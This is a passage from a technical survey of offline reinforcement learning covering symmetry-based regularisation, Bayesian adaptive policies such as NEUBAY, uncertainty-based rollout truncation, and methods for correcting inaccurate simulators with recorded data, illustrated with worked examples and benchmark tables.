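They compared the two on batches of only 10 episodes, all recorded with the shoulder in the same position. One algorithm was CQL. The other was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values from recorded actions and then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the better ones. For IQL, the rotations applied only to the policy network. The returns in new positions were:

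| Algorithm and batch | No rotations | Augmented data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, half expert | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, noisy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, half expert | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, noisy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first column is further evidence of the generalisation gap. CQL without rotations had a perfect return in the training position on all three batches, but at most 0.54 elsewhere. Using rotations helped a lot, whether through augmentation or a consistency loss. The consistency loss was much better than augmentation for IQL on the two imperfect batches, but for CQL it was clearly better only on expert data. The consistency loss also had one more setting to tune, and the researchers chose that setting partly by its results in other new positions, which a batch method could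 not do.

These results support the use of known symmetries more than the claim about pessimism. The batch experiments did not vary the amount of pessimism. For IQL, applying the rotations only to the value estimates, where any pessimism would be, made almost no difference. The improvement came from making the policy network symmetric.

The method also requires someone to know the symmetry in advance. The cart has one, since a pole leaning left needs the mirror image of the push that a pole leaning right needs. With a consistency loss, recordings of right leans could also train the policy for left leans, without new data. On a sloping track the mirror image would be wrong, and the same loss would force the policy to treat the two sides alike even if the recordings showed that they differ.

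## Longer rollouts and adaptive policies instead of pessimism

A pessimistic policy avoids actions that are missing from the batch, so it never tests whether they are good. Bayesian methods still train only on the batch, but they average over all the dynamics that are plausible given that data. They also give the policy a memory, so that after deployment it can use its observations to infer which of these dynamics apply.

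### The worst case and the average

Let J(π, m) be the return of policy π in model m. In this notation, RAMBO's worst-case objective is:

maximise over π ( minimum over plausible m of J(π, m) )

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, propose to maximise the average instead:

maximise over π ( average over m of J(π, m), weighted by P(m | D) )

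P(m | D) is the probability of model m given the batch D. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(m) · P(D | m), the model's probability before anyone saw the data times the probability that it would produce D.

Suppose that firm pushes drop the pole either 10% or 0.5% of the time, and that both rates seemed equally likely at first. Four firm pushes without a fall have a probability of 66% in the first case and 98% in the second, so the batch shifts the odds to 40:60. The returns are then:

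| Policy | If firm pushes fail 10% of the time | If they fail 0.5% of the time | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push gently | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Always push firmly | 9.2 | 66.9 | 9.2 | 43.7 |

The worst-case objective selects gentle pushes, while the average objective selects firm ones, which have a 40% chance of a return of 9.2. Memory does not improve these odds within an episode, because it can help only if the episode continues after a mistake, and here the first fall ends it.

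### Learning which model is the real one

Ghosh and colleagues describe a room with four doors, where an image shows which one is unlocked and trying a locked door does no harm. A policy trained on a small batch of images will misread some new ones. If it chooses its action from the current state alone, it will then try the same locked door forever, because the state hasn't changed. A policy that remembers its failed attempt can try another door.

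More generally, Ghosh and colleagues show that maximising the average amounts to solving a task in which each episode takes place in a model drawn from P(m | D) and hidden from the policy. They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) because the hidden part is what cannot be learned from the batch. The best policy needs only the current state and how much the episode so far has raised or lowered the probability of each model. They prove that a policy without memory can do far worse, however pessimistic it is.

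Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a task with no states in which each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The batch contains 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and none of the second. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the rewards, and the predictions differed about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a big enough penalty for this disagreement, a policy always pulls the first arm and collects a total reward of about 50 over 100 pulls, however good the second arm is. Without the penalty, the trained policy tried the second arm briefly and then settled on the better one.

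A simple rule shows what is at stake. Pull the second arm ten times, keep pulling it if it paid at least six times, and otherwise switch to the first arm. The expected earnings from 100 pulls, for the five payout rates that Ni and colleagues used in their tests, are:

| Payout rate of the second arm | Always the first arm | Always the second arm | Ten trial pulls, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1 | 45.1 |
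| 30% | 50 | 30 | 47.1 |
| 55% | 50 | 55 | 52.8 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 | 67.3 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 99.0 |
| Average | 50 | 51 | 62.3 |

In the worst case, the trial pulls lose about 5, so the first arm is better under the worst-case objective. On average, the trial pulls gain 12. Almost all of this gain comes from memory, since always pulling the second arm gains only 1. Ni and colleagues' trained policy showed the same pattern, doing slightly worse than the pessimistic policy when the second arm was bad and much better when it was good.

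The average depends on which payout rates count as plausible, and the batch contains no information about the second arm. The networks' predictions for that arm come from their random starting weights and from how they generalise from the first arm. If all the predictions had been low, the policy would have gained nothing by trying the second arm.

### Why the rollouts have to be long

Without a penalty, nothing holds down the overrated values of edge-of-reach states at the end of short rollouts. Taking the lowest of several Q-values, as RAVL does, would help, but it would also discourage the uncertain actions that the policy is supposed to explore. Ni and colleagues instead make the rollouts so long that the final value hardly counts. If that value is wrong by ε, and each update along an H-step rollout adds an error of at most δ, the error at the start is at most

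δ · (1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴ · ε

With γ = 0.99, the weight γᴴ on the value estimate at the end of a rollout is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.076 after 256. An overestimate of 1,000 there therefore adds about 950 to the first value in a 5-step rollout, but only about 76 in a 256-step one.

Long rollouts also make value estimates less likely to grow without limit. If the network's estimate for the last state is always c times its estimate for the first, the estimates diverge when c · γᴴ exceeds 1. With 5-step rollouts, this happens when c is a little over 1.05, whereas with 256 steps c would have to be about 13.

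The drawback is that longer rollouts rely more on the model. In a 256-step rollout, simulated rewards carry 92% of the weight, and compounding errors may have made the later ones meaningless. Rollouts should therefore be long but stop where the model is inaccurate.

### Stopping where the model is unreliable

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed choosing the rollout length separately for each state. They treat the model's error as if it were a reward, and learn by bootstrapping how much of it a rollout of h steps would accumulate:

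E(s, a, h) = (error of the model's prediction for s and a) + γ · average of E(s′, a′, h−1)

The algorithm calculates value targets for several rollout lengths and averages them, giving less weight to lengths with a larger expected error E. The weights are proportional to exp(−E/τ), where τ is a setting. In a grid of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth, this method learned faster than a model-free one, while a fixed rollout length made the values diverge.

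Xiao and colleagues' algorithm collected new data as it learned, so it could measure the model's error on the actions its policy had come to prefer. A batch method cannot measure this error for actions missing from its data, but it can calculate an ensemble's disagreement for any state and action. Two earlier batch methods, MOPP and TATU, stopped rollouts when the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, but they also capped rollouts at 16 and 5 steps respectively, and Ni and colleagues removed this cap.

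Their algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), works as follows:

1. Train 128 neural networks on the batch to predict the next state and the reward, and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
2. Calculate how much the 100 models disagree about each recorded state and action. The largest disagreement becomes the threshold.
3. Pick a random point in a recorded episode, and give the policy everything up to that point as its memory.
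4. Pick one of the 100 models and simulate from there, using the same model throughout.
5. Stop when the episode terminates, when it reaches the task's maximum length, or when the disagreement exceeds the threshold. Only termination sets the value of the future to 0.
6. Train the policy and the Q-functions, both of which have a memory, on the recorded and simulated parts of these episodes.
7. Return to line 3.

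Line 4 differs from MBPO, which picks a new model at every step. If the model kept changing, the policy could learn nothing about later steps from earlier ones. With a single model, a surprising result early in the rollout helps the policy identify which model is running and so predict what will happen next. Line 3 requires whole episodes, so NEUBAY cannot learn from a shuffled batch of separate transitions.

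Each model also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting point can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. Predictions within this limit can still be wrong. Ni and colleagues tested models from six batches on three kinds of recorded action sequences each. The largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations without layer normalisation and in none with it.

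In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) apply the same kind of stopping rule to training the model itself. Their model learns by predicting many steps ahead from its own predictions, which wastes computation early in training, when the later predictions are mostly noise. They stop each training rollout when the predictions from five parts of the network differ too much, so the rollouts lengthen as the model improves. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, this took about 72% less rollout computation than always predicting 32 steps, with similar accuracy. Always predicting 8 steps gave a slightly lower error over 32 steps but a higher one over 160. When they trained a policy in the resulting model, they still used an uncertainty penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors.

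### How much the long rollouts matter

Ni and colleagues varied the stopping rule and left NEUBAY's other settings unchanged. The average scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion batches, from the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah robots, were:

| When the rollout stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| Disagreement exceeds the largest in the batch | 80.1 |
| Disagreement exceeds 99.9% of the values in the batch | 69.6 |
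| Disagreement exceeds 99% | 45.1 |
| Disagreement exceeds 90% | 22.5 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

Lowering the threshold from its largest value (1.0) to the 90% level (0.9) reduced the score from 80.1 to 22.5, even though it should have made the simulated steps more accurate. The rollouts shrank to 1 to 10 steps, whereas with the highest threshold a quarter of the rollouts in a typical task lasted at least 64 to 512 steps. The value estimates also rose far above the returns the policies earned. HalfCheetah was again affected less than the other robots. With 10-step rollouts on the medium-expert batches, it scored 98.7 and Hopper scored 3.2.

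The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the highest threshold. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by tuning alone, and it fits the collapse that Sims and colleagues saw when they removed the penalty from short rollouts.

NEUBAY is also somewhat conservative. Its learning targets use the lower of two Q-values, and on most batches the recorded steps had at least half the weight in training. Replacing the Q-learning component with standard SAC reduced the average from 80.1 to 70.3, a much smaller drop than short rollouts caused.

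### Comparison with pessimistic methods

NEUBAY's average was below that of the best pessimistic method on all four groups of batches:

| Benchmark | Batches | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NeoRL uses the same three robots as the D4RL group, but its data come from less varied policies. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. NEUBAY did have the highest average score on 7 of the 33 batches, although the lead was statistically significant on only 3. (Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each batch by testing in the true environment, as is common for these benchmarks.)

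NEUBAY's results depended on the kind of batch. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 5 of 11 batches from poor behaviour policies, 5 of 7 from better policies with moderately varied data, and 3 of 15 from better policies with narrow coverage. They suspect that the ensemble represents the plausible dynamics badly when the data are narrow. If all the models make the same mistake, neither their average nor the stopping rule reveals it.

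Adding a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY helped on some batches. On Hopper medium, a narrow batch, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But the same penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and one 25 times as strong lowered it to 57.4. On the four AntMaze batches where NEUBAY's score was more than negligible, every penalty that Ni and colleagues tried reduced the average from 43.2 to 12.0 or less. The best strength differed from batch to batch, so the penalty brings back the tuning that NEUBAY was meant to avoid.

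Long rollouts can also be combined with pessimism. ADM-v2, a concurrent method by Ni and colleagues, simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. It did well on the standard benchmarks, and its longest rollouts were most useful when the penalty was strong. MOReL had already used rollouts of up to 500 steps with its HALT state.

The value of memory is less clear than in the bandit. When Ni and colleagues removed memory from NEUBAY, the D4RL locomotion average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. On the four AntMaze batches, however, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. They suggest that a single observation is often enough to identify the dynamics of a running robot, whereas a policy in a maze has to gather information about the layout over time. Most of NEUBAY's success on the locomotion tasks therefore seems to come from long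 rollouts rather than adapting after deployment.

### What exploration costs after deployment

Standard benchmarks are a poor test of adaptation, because they usually score a policy in the same environment that produced the data. A later position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026), proposes adding up the returns over several consecutive episodes, in environments that may differ from the recorded one, so that what a policy learns in the first episode can raise its return in the next. It also argues that pessimism does lasting harm when training continues after deployment, because a policy that almost never takes an action will rarely collect the data that would show the action to be good.

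The Bayesian policy explores when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from exploring. Trying a bad arm in the bandit loses a few payouts, but trying a bad treatment in a hospital could harm a patient. Suppose the ensemble gives an untried treatment a 90% chance of a benefit worth 20 and a 10% chance of harm worth −100. The average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the policy tries it. But the 10% comes from models trained without data on the treatment. If the real chance of harm is 30%, the average is −16.

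Memory limits harm only if the harm appears before the policy repeats the treatment, and it cannot protect the first patient. A policy could also weigh bad outcomes more heavily and still learn from experience, but this would bring back some of the pessimism. The position paper accepts that pessimism suits high-stakes uses, and Ni and colleagues suggest in their guidelines for NEUBAY restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

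## Correcting an inaccurate simulator with real data

In the earlier example, the simulator left out wheel slip, so firm pushes dropped the pole 1% of the time in simulation instead of the real 10%. Recordings of real firm pushes can reveal this systematic error. An algorithm can then keep the simulator and give less weight to transitions that look unrealistic, or it can use the recordings to change the simulator.

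### Weighting simulated transitions

Suppose an algorithm learns Q-values from a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. It can make the simulated ones count as if they had come from the real environment by multiplying the squared error on each by

weight = P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)

A fall after a firm push is 10 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, so it gets a weight of 10. A firm push without a fall gets a weight of 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. Among 1,000 simulated firm pushes, about 10 end in falls, with a total weight of 100, and the other 990 have a total weight of 900, so the weighted fall rate is 10%, as in reality.

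Nobody knows the real probabilities, but two classifiers can estimate the ratio. Both learn to distinguish recorded transitions from simulated ones. One sees the state, the action and the next state, while the other sees only the state and the action. Writing the odds as p/(1 − p), where p is a classifier's probability that a transition is real, gives

weight = odds(real | s, a, s′) / odds(real | s, a)

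This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds in the numerator depend on how often the state and action occur in each dataset and on how likely the next state is under that dataset's dynamics. The odds in the denominator depend only on how often the state and action occur, so dividing by them leaves the ratio of the transition probabilities.

For example, suppose the classifiers give probabilities of 0.2 with the next state and 0.5 without it. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so the weight is 0.25, which means the next state is four times as likely in the simulator as in reality. If both classifiers had given 0.2, the weight would have been 1. The state and action would be rarer in the batch than in the simulated data, but the next state would be equally likely in the simulator and in reality.

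*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced DARC, an algorithm that uses two such classifiers to adjust the simulated rewards. DARC keeps collecting real transitions, though less often than simulated ones, so it is not a batch method. According to *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024), DARC trains a policy whose trajectories in the simulator resemble those of the best policy in reality. When the two environments differ a lot, that policy can perform poorly in reality because it produces different trajectories there. If the simulated cart has a weak motor, for instance, the policy may learn to push hard and then overshoot on the real track.

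### H2O

H2O, a method from 2022, combines the weights with a value penalty and needs no new real data. Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, describe its objective as the sum of three terms:

- α · (log Σ ω(s, a) · exp Q(s, a) − average Q over recorded actions)
- average of (Q − target)² over recorded transitions
- average of weight · (Q − target)² over simulated transitions

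The first term is a penalty like the one in CQL, and α sets its strength. Unlike CQL, H2O includes ω, which is largest where the real and simulated next-state distributions differ most. H2O therefore lowers values where the simulator seems to be wrong, instead of lowering the values of unusual actions as CQL does.

The algorithm needs the penalty as well as the weights. A weight near 0 prevents it from learning from an unrealistic transition, but the Q-value of that action then depends on how the network generalises, and could be far too high without a penalty.

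H2O can run with a fixed batch, but the batch may not contain enough data to make its weights accurate. If a state-action pair is rare in the batch, both classifiers give probabilities near 0, and the weight is the ratio of two tiny odds. Changing one of the probabilities from 0.001 to 0.002 then doubles or halves the weight. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the batch has gaps, which is also where a simulator would be most useful.

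*H2O+* (2023), which describes a successor, argues that the original method's explicit estimate of the difference in dynamics is demanding to compute and prone to error. It also argues that the original's CQL-style penalty is too conservative, so learning from the simulator may first have to correct values that are too low.

Sifaou and Simeone extend H2O to several simulators that differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need. Their method trains a few policies on different random halves of the batch. It then chooses the simulator whose data should be most informative, per unit of computation, about which policy is best. On HalfCheetah, with 250,000 recorded transitions and simulators whose gravity was 1.25, 2 or 2.75 times too strong, the method did better than always using the simulator that needed the least computation or always using the most accurate one. Their theoretical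 guarantee assumes that the most accurate simulator is the real environment, which a batch method cannot interact with.

### Limited data and an inaccurate simulator

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators*, propose a method for cases in which real data are scarce as well. Their method, ORIS, works as follows:

1. Train a generative adversarial network on the recorded states. Its generator learns to produce similar states, and its discriminator learns to tell the generated states from the recorded ones.
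2. Start each simulated rollout from a generated state, with a little noise added.
3. Run either a random policy or the current one for a fixed number of steps.
4. Update the Q-function on recorded and simulated transitions, multiplying the squared error on each simulated one by w(s).
5. Update the policy, and return to line 2.

The weight is

w(s) = 1 − 2D(s), kept between a small positive minimum and a maximum

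where D(s) is the discriminator's probability that the state is a recorded one. For states that resemble the batch, D is about 0.5 and the weight is close to the minimum. For unfamiliar states, D is near 0 and the weight is at or near the maximum.

Unlike the weights in H2O, w(s) does not depend on whether the simulated next state is realistic. Hou and colleagues reason that simulated transitions conflict with real ones only where the batch has data. But this means ORIS relies on the simulator most where there is no real data to check it against. If the operator never let the pole lean 10 degrees, ORIS would learn to right the pole from that angle using only a simulator that doesn't model wheel slip.

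They tested ORIS on 12 D4RL batches from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The original simulated robots served as the real environment, and altered versions served as the inaccurate simulator. The average scores were:

| Error in the simulator | Policy trained only in the simulator | H2O | ORIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 27.8 | 33.6 | 74.5 |
| Friction reduced to 30% | 58.2 | 35.5 | 77.6 |
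| Random noise added to actions | 32.8 | 38.5 | 72.8 |

The best method without a simulator averaged 66.8, so ORIS gained something on average from each of the three, but it did worse in some settings. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert batch with doubled gravity, ORIS scored 74.5, while the best method without a simulator scored 94.0. With data from random actions and a simulator with too little friction, ignoring the batch worked much better on Walker2d, scoring 76.1 against 22.5.

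H2O's scores are surprisingly low, given that CQL averaged 59.1 on the same batches without any simulator. With doubled gravity, H2O beat CQL on three of the four HalfCheetah batches, but on the other two robots it was far behind except on data from random actions. Hou and colleagues ran H2O themselves for comparison with their own method, so it may be able to score higher. They attribute the low scores to starting its rollouts at the beginning of the task, because the robots fell before reaching any useful states.

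Hou and colleagues' test on the Hopper batch from a policy's training history supports this explanation. Starting the rollouts at the beginning of the task reduced ORIS's score by 46.9%, while replacing its weights with H2O's reduced it by only about 9.4%. Most of the advantage over H2O therefore came from where the rollouts started. MBPO's branched rollouts have the same advantage over rollouts from the beginning of the task. On the same Hopper batch, ORIS lost only 8% of its score with just 5% of the trajectories.

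They also trained a real robot arm to pick up a block and place it at a target. The batch came from a simple hand-written controller, and they used a standard simulator without adjusting it to their robot. ORIS placed the block correctly in 98.7% of trials. A policy trained only in the simulator succeeded in 27.6%, the best method without a simulator in 4.0%, and H2O in none. The only real data ORIS needs is a fixed batch, but its good result on the arm depended on the simulator being adequate in states missing from that batch.

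### Transitions that the simulator never produces

Weighting changes how much each simulated transition counts, but it cannot add transitions that the simulator never produces. Suppose the pole never falls after a firm push in the simulator, but falls 10% of the time on the real cart. Every simulated firm push then ends with the pole upright and has a weight of 0.9. Because these weights are equal, they do not change the average outcome, and the value estimated from the simulated pushes stays at 100 unless recorded falls are added.

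Rare transitions cause a milder form of the problem. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of weighted samples by their average squared weight to estimate how many unweighted samples would be as informative. If 1% of simulated firm pushes end in a fall, 1,000 pushes are about as informative as 550 unweighted ones. If only 0.1% do, each fall has a weight of 100, and 1,000 pushes are about as informative as 90 unweighted ones.

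Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that deterministic dynamics are an extreme case. If a push always leads to one state in reality and a different one in the simulator, the correct weight for the simulated transition is 0, however small the difference. The real transition would need an infinite weight. Many physics simulators are deterministic, so exact weights would discard nearly everything they generate. Practical methods avoid this only because their classifiers are imperfect. DARC, for example, adds noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting, which also makes small differences between next states harder to detect.

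Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, study the reverse situation, in which the batch is biased and the algorithm can also experiment in the real environment. They cite a proof that, in bandit problems, no algorithm can be sure to benefit from biased data without some prior knowledge of the size of the bias. Their own bounds assume this knowledge for every state and action. Even then, the biased data save real trials of an inferior action only if the possible bias is small compared with how much worse that action is than the best one. With a fixed batch and a simulator, the recordings can indicate the size of the simulator's bias, but only for the states and actions they contain.

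### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo and colleagues use a control variate, a statistical device that can extract information from a simulator without adopting its bias. Suppose that ten real episodes of a task have an average return of 60. Simulated episodes from the same ten starting positions average 75, and simulated episodes from 10,000 typical starting positions average 70. The ten positions were evidently easier than usual by about 5, so a better estimate of the real average is

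60 − (75 − 70) = 55

The simulator overestimated the return by 15 on the ten real starts, but a constant error cancels in the subtraction. How much the correction helps depends on whether the starting positions that give high returns in the simulator also give high returns in reality. With the best multiplier for the correction and unlimited simulation, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated returns, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%.

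Hemo and colleagues apply this idea to the Bellman update. For each recorded state and action, they reset the simulator to that state, take that action and note the simulated next state. This gives two errors for the same Q-value. One, δ_real, uses the recorded next state in its target, and the other, δ_sim, uses the simulated one. The algorithm then minimises

average over recorded pairs of (δ_real² − λ · δ_sim²) + λ · average over simulated pairs of (w · δ_sim²)

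Here w corrects for differences in how often each state-action pair occurs in the two datasets. The two simulated terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average even if the simulator is badly wrong. Because w does not depend on the next state, it does not become zero or infinite when the dynamics are deterministic. Hemo and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are unbiased if w is exact. In practice, a classifier estimates w, and the algorithm does not use the simulator for pairs where w is very large. It also sets λ from the data, so a simulator whose errors are unrelated to the real ones has little influence.

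The simulator can reduce only the noise from which states and actions happen to be in the batch, not the noise from the real next states. In the pushing example, the four firm pushes without a fall would still make firm pushes look perfect. The method also does not fill gaps in coverage, since it is designed to reproduce what more real data of the same kind would show.

On a simulated humanoid robot with altered gravity, the control variate gave more accurate Q-values than real data alone, however many real samples there were. With very few real samples, simply mixing real and simulated data was even more accurate, but the control variate overtook it at about 2,000 samples. When Hemo and colleagues used the control variate to improve policies, it did about as well as the alternatives with a slightly or moderately inaccurate simulator. With a very inaccurate one, it was clearly the best on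 the four-legged Ant and joint best on Walker2D.

Those policies kept collecting real data as they changed. Hemo and colleagues also describe a version for a fixed batch, which adds the control variate to CQL. It did better than mixing real and simulated data, or using real data alone, on Hopper and a puck-sliding task. This version assumes that the behaviour policy is known, so that the same policy can generate the simulated data. That is realistic if engineers trained a policy in the simulator and then used it to make the recordings, but not for hospital records. The simulator must also be able to start from any recorded state, so the recordings must include the full state.

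### Learning the simulator's error

Changing the simulator can add transitions that it never produced before. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) describes a simple way to do this from a fixed batch. Its method, HyMOPO, runs the simulator on every recorded state and action, compares the result with the recorded next state, and trains a network f to predict the difference:

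corrected next state = simulated next state + f(s, a)

Suppose the simulator predicts that a firm push raises the cart's speed by 0.20, while the recordings show an average increase of 0.17 because the wheels slip. The network learns a correction of −0.03. The simulator still supplies the laws of motion, so the network has less to learn than a dynamics model trained from scratch.

HyMOPO otherwise resembles MOPO. It needs no new real data, but the correction is reliable only near the recorded transitions. If the batch contains no firm pushes, it has no data on how much the wheels slip during one, and f may even make an accurate prediction worse.

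### Training a model on its own predictions

Talvitie's Hallucinated Replay trains a model on its own predicted states to keep errors from compounding in a rollout. Suppose a recording shows a pole's angle at 2.0 degrees, then 2.4, then 3.0, and the model predicts 2.6 for the second angle. Ordinary training teaches the model to go from 2.4 to 3.0. Hallucinated Replay also teaches it to go from its own prediction, 2.6, to 3.0, so that the next step returns the rollout to the recorded trajectory.

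Talvitie proves a bound in which the error that matters is the one the model makes when starting from its own predictions. This error is more closely related to the quality of the resulting plans than the ordinary one-step error is. For deterministic environments, he also gives an algorithm with a performance guarantee that allows for a model class too limited to represent the true dynamics. (In random environments, the same training can teach the model false transitions, as in the earlier coin example.)

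A fixed batch can supply the data for correcting the model, provided it preserves the order of the steps. Short recordings limit the benefit, because a 10-step episode contains no state that could correct the model's prediction at step 11. The batch also records what happened only after the actions that the behaviour policy took, so if a new policy takes other actions and the model makes errors, there is no recorded trajectory to correct them against.

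### Training a model against policies that exploit it

Dann and colleagues choose the training data with exploitation in mind. They look for the model whose worst error in valuing any policy is as small as possible:

minimise over models ( maximise over policies |V(real) − V(model)| )

where V is the value of the policy in each environment. RAMBO also has two opposing players, but it looks for a bad model in order to train a cautious policy. Dann and colleagues look for a policy that the model misjudges in order to train a better model.

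Searching through all policies for the worst one seems hopeless, since nobody knows their real values. Dann and colleagues replace this search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Let e(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, which measures how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic dynamics, it is simply the distance between the two next states. Let L be the most that the model's value can change per unit of distance. One wrong prediction can then change the estimated value of what follows by at most L · e. Adding up these effects along a real trajectory, much as in the proof of the simulation lemma, gives

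|V(real) − V(model)| ≤ γ · L · E[e(s₀, a₀) + γ · e(s₁, a₁) + γ² · e(s₂, a₂) + …]

The expectation on the right is a discounted return whose reward is the model's error. A standard algorithm can therefore look for the policy that maximises this return by acting in the real environment and earning a reward wherever the model is wrong. Dann and colleagues call this problem the Error-MDP.

They describe the two searches as dual, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. The policy that accumulates the most error need not be the one whose estimated value is most wrong, because errors can cancel or concern things that do not affect the reward. For example, the error-seeking policy could go to a television because the model cannot reproduce its static, even though the static does not affect any policy's value.

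### The coverage constant

A second bound relates the worst value error to the data on which the model trains. Suppose that, for every policy, the expected discounted number of visits to each state and action is at most κ times the share of the data devoted to it. Then

largest value error ≤ γ · L · κ · (average of e over the data)

The earlier task with a windy gap shows how large κ can be. If the windy region makes up 0.1% of the data and a policy spends a tenth of its steps there, then with γ = 0.99 it makes 10 discounted visits, and κ is at least 10/0.001 = 10,000. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change this ratio, but raising the windy region's share of the data to a tenth would reduce it to 100. If some policy reaches a state and action that never appear together in the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

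The algorithm therefore collects data where the model is wrong. In the version for neural networks, each round has four steps:

1. Run the sampling policy in the real environment and record the transitions.
2. Train a critic, a network that learns to score real next states higher than predicted ones. A limit on how steeply its scores can change makes the difference in scores an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.
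3. Update the model so that its predictions score higher.
4. Train the sampling policy to seek transitions where the scores differ most, with some of the task's own reward added.

The added task reward keeps the policy from wasting real samples on simulator errors that don't matter for the task, such as errors in how a robot tumbles after it has fallen.

### How much the targeted data helped

Dann and colleagues tested prediction accuracy on the five control tasks whose initial data contained too few difficult transitions. Their algorithm could request real samples from any state and action. The ordinary model had only the initial data. The prediction errors were:

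| Task | Difficult regions, ordinary model | Difficult regions, new method | Whole space, ordinary model | Whole space, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

The error in the difficult regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the average error over the whole space rose, which fits the aim of giving up some accuracy in easy regions for more in difficult ones. However, the new method received extra real data that the ordinary model did not. A third model given the same number of extra samples from random places would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing where to sample.

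The method can also become unstable if it gives difficult samples too much weight. On Hopper, Dann and colleagues limited the weight of any one sample to 3 and got an error of 0.077 in the difficult regions. With weights of up to 10, the error was 0.119 and varied more between runs.

In the earlier comparison of policies trained entirely in learned simulators, both methods had a million real steps, but only the new one gave good policies on all four tasks. According to the appendix, Dann and colleagues fitted the final simulator, a separate network, by ordinary maximum likelihood to the data that the error-seeking policy had collected. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from the choice of data rather than from a new way of fitting the model.

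They do argue that maximum likelihood is inefficient for this purpose. Their example is a sequence of coins, most of which land heads 25% of the time and a few 75% of the time. Maximum likelihood moves the prediction towards the average probability of heads, but predicting 25% would give a smaller average error in the probabilities. But this argument concerns predicting a sequence of varying distributions, as when the sampling policy keeps changing. They note that maximum likelihood has no such disadvantage for estimating one fixed distribution from a batch.

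This method needs data that a strictly fixed batch cannot supply. Dann and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the difficult transitions in an existing dataset, but they did not test this, and it would not help with missing transitions. Active sampling can also be dangerous. In a hospital, a policy designed to find the model's errors would give patients the treatments whose effects are least understood.

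### Repairing a model with human judgements

People can often see that a simulated event is impossible even if they could not perform the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose using such judgements to repair a learned dynamics model. A person compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a rollout, then the model's predicted chance that the person prefers rollout A to rollout B is

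1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training adjusts the model so that these predictions match the person's choices, which makes realistic transitions more probable and unrealistic ones less so.

People comparing rollouts have to be asked which one is more realistic, not which one is more successful. In one example, a rollout reaches the goal of a maze in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while a route that goes around the wall takes 7. Someone asked which rollout performs the task better might choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the simulator's error.

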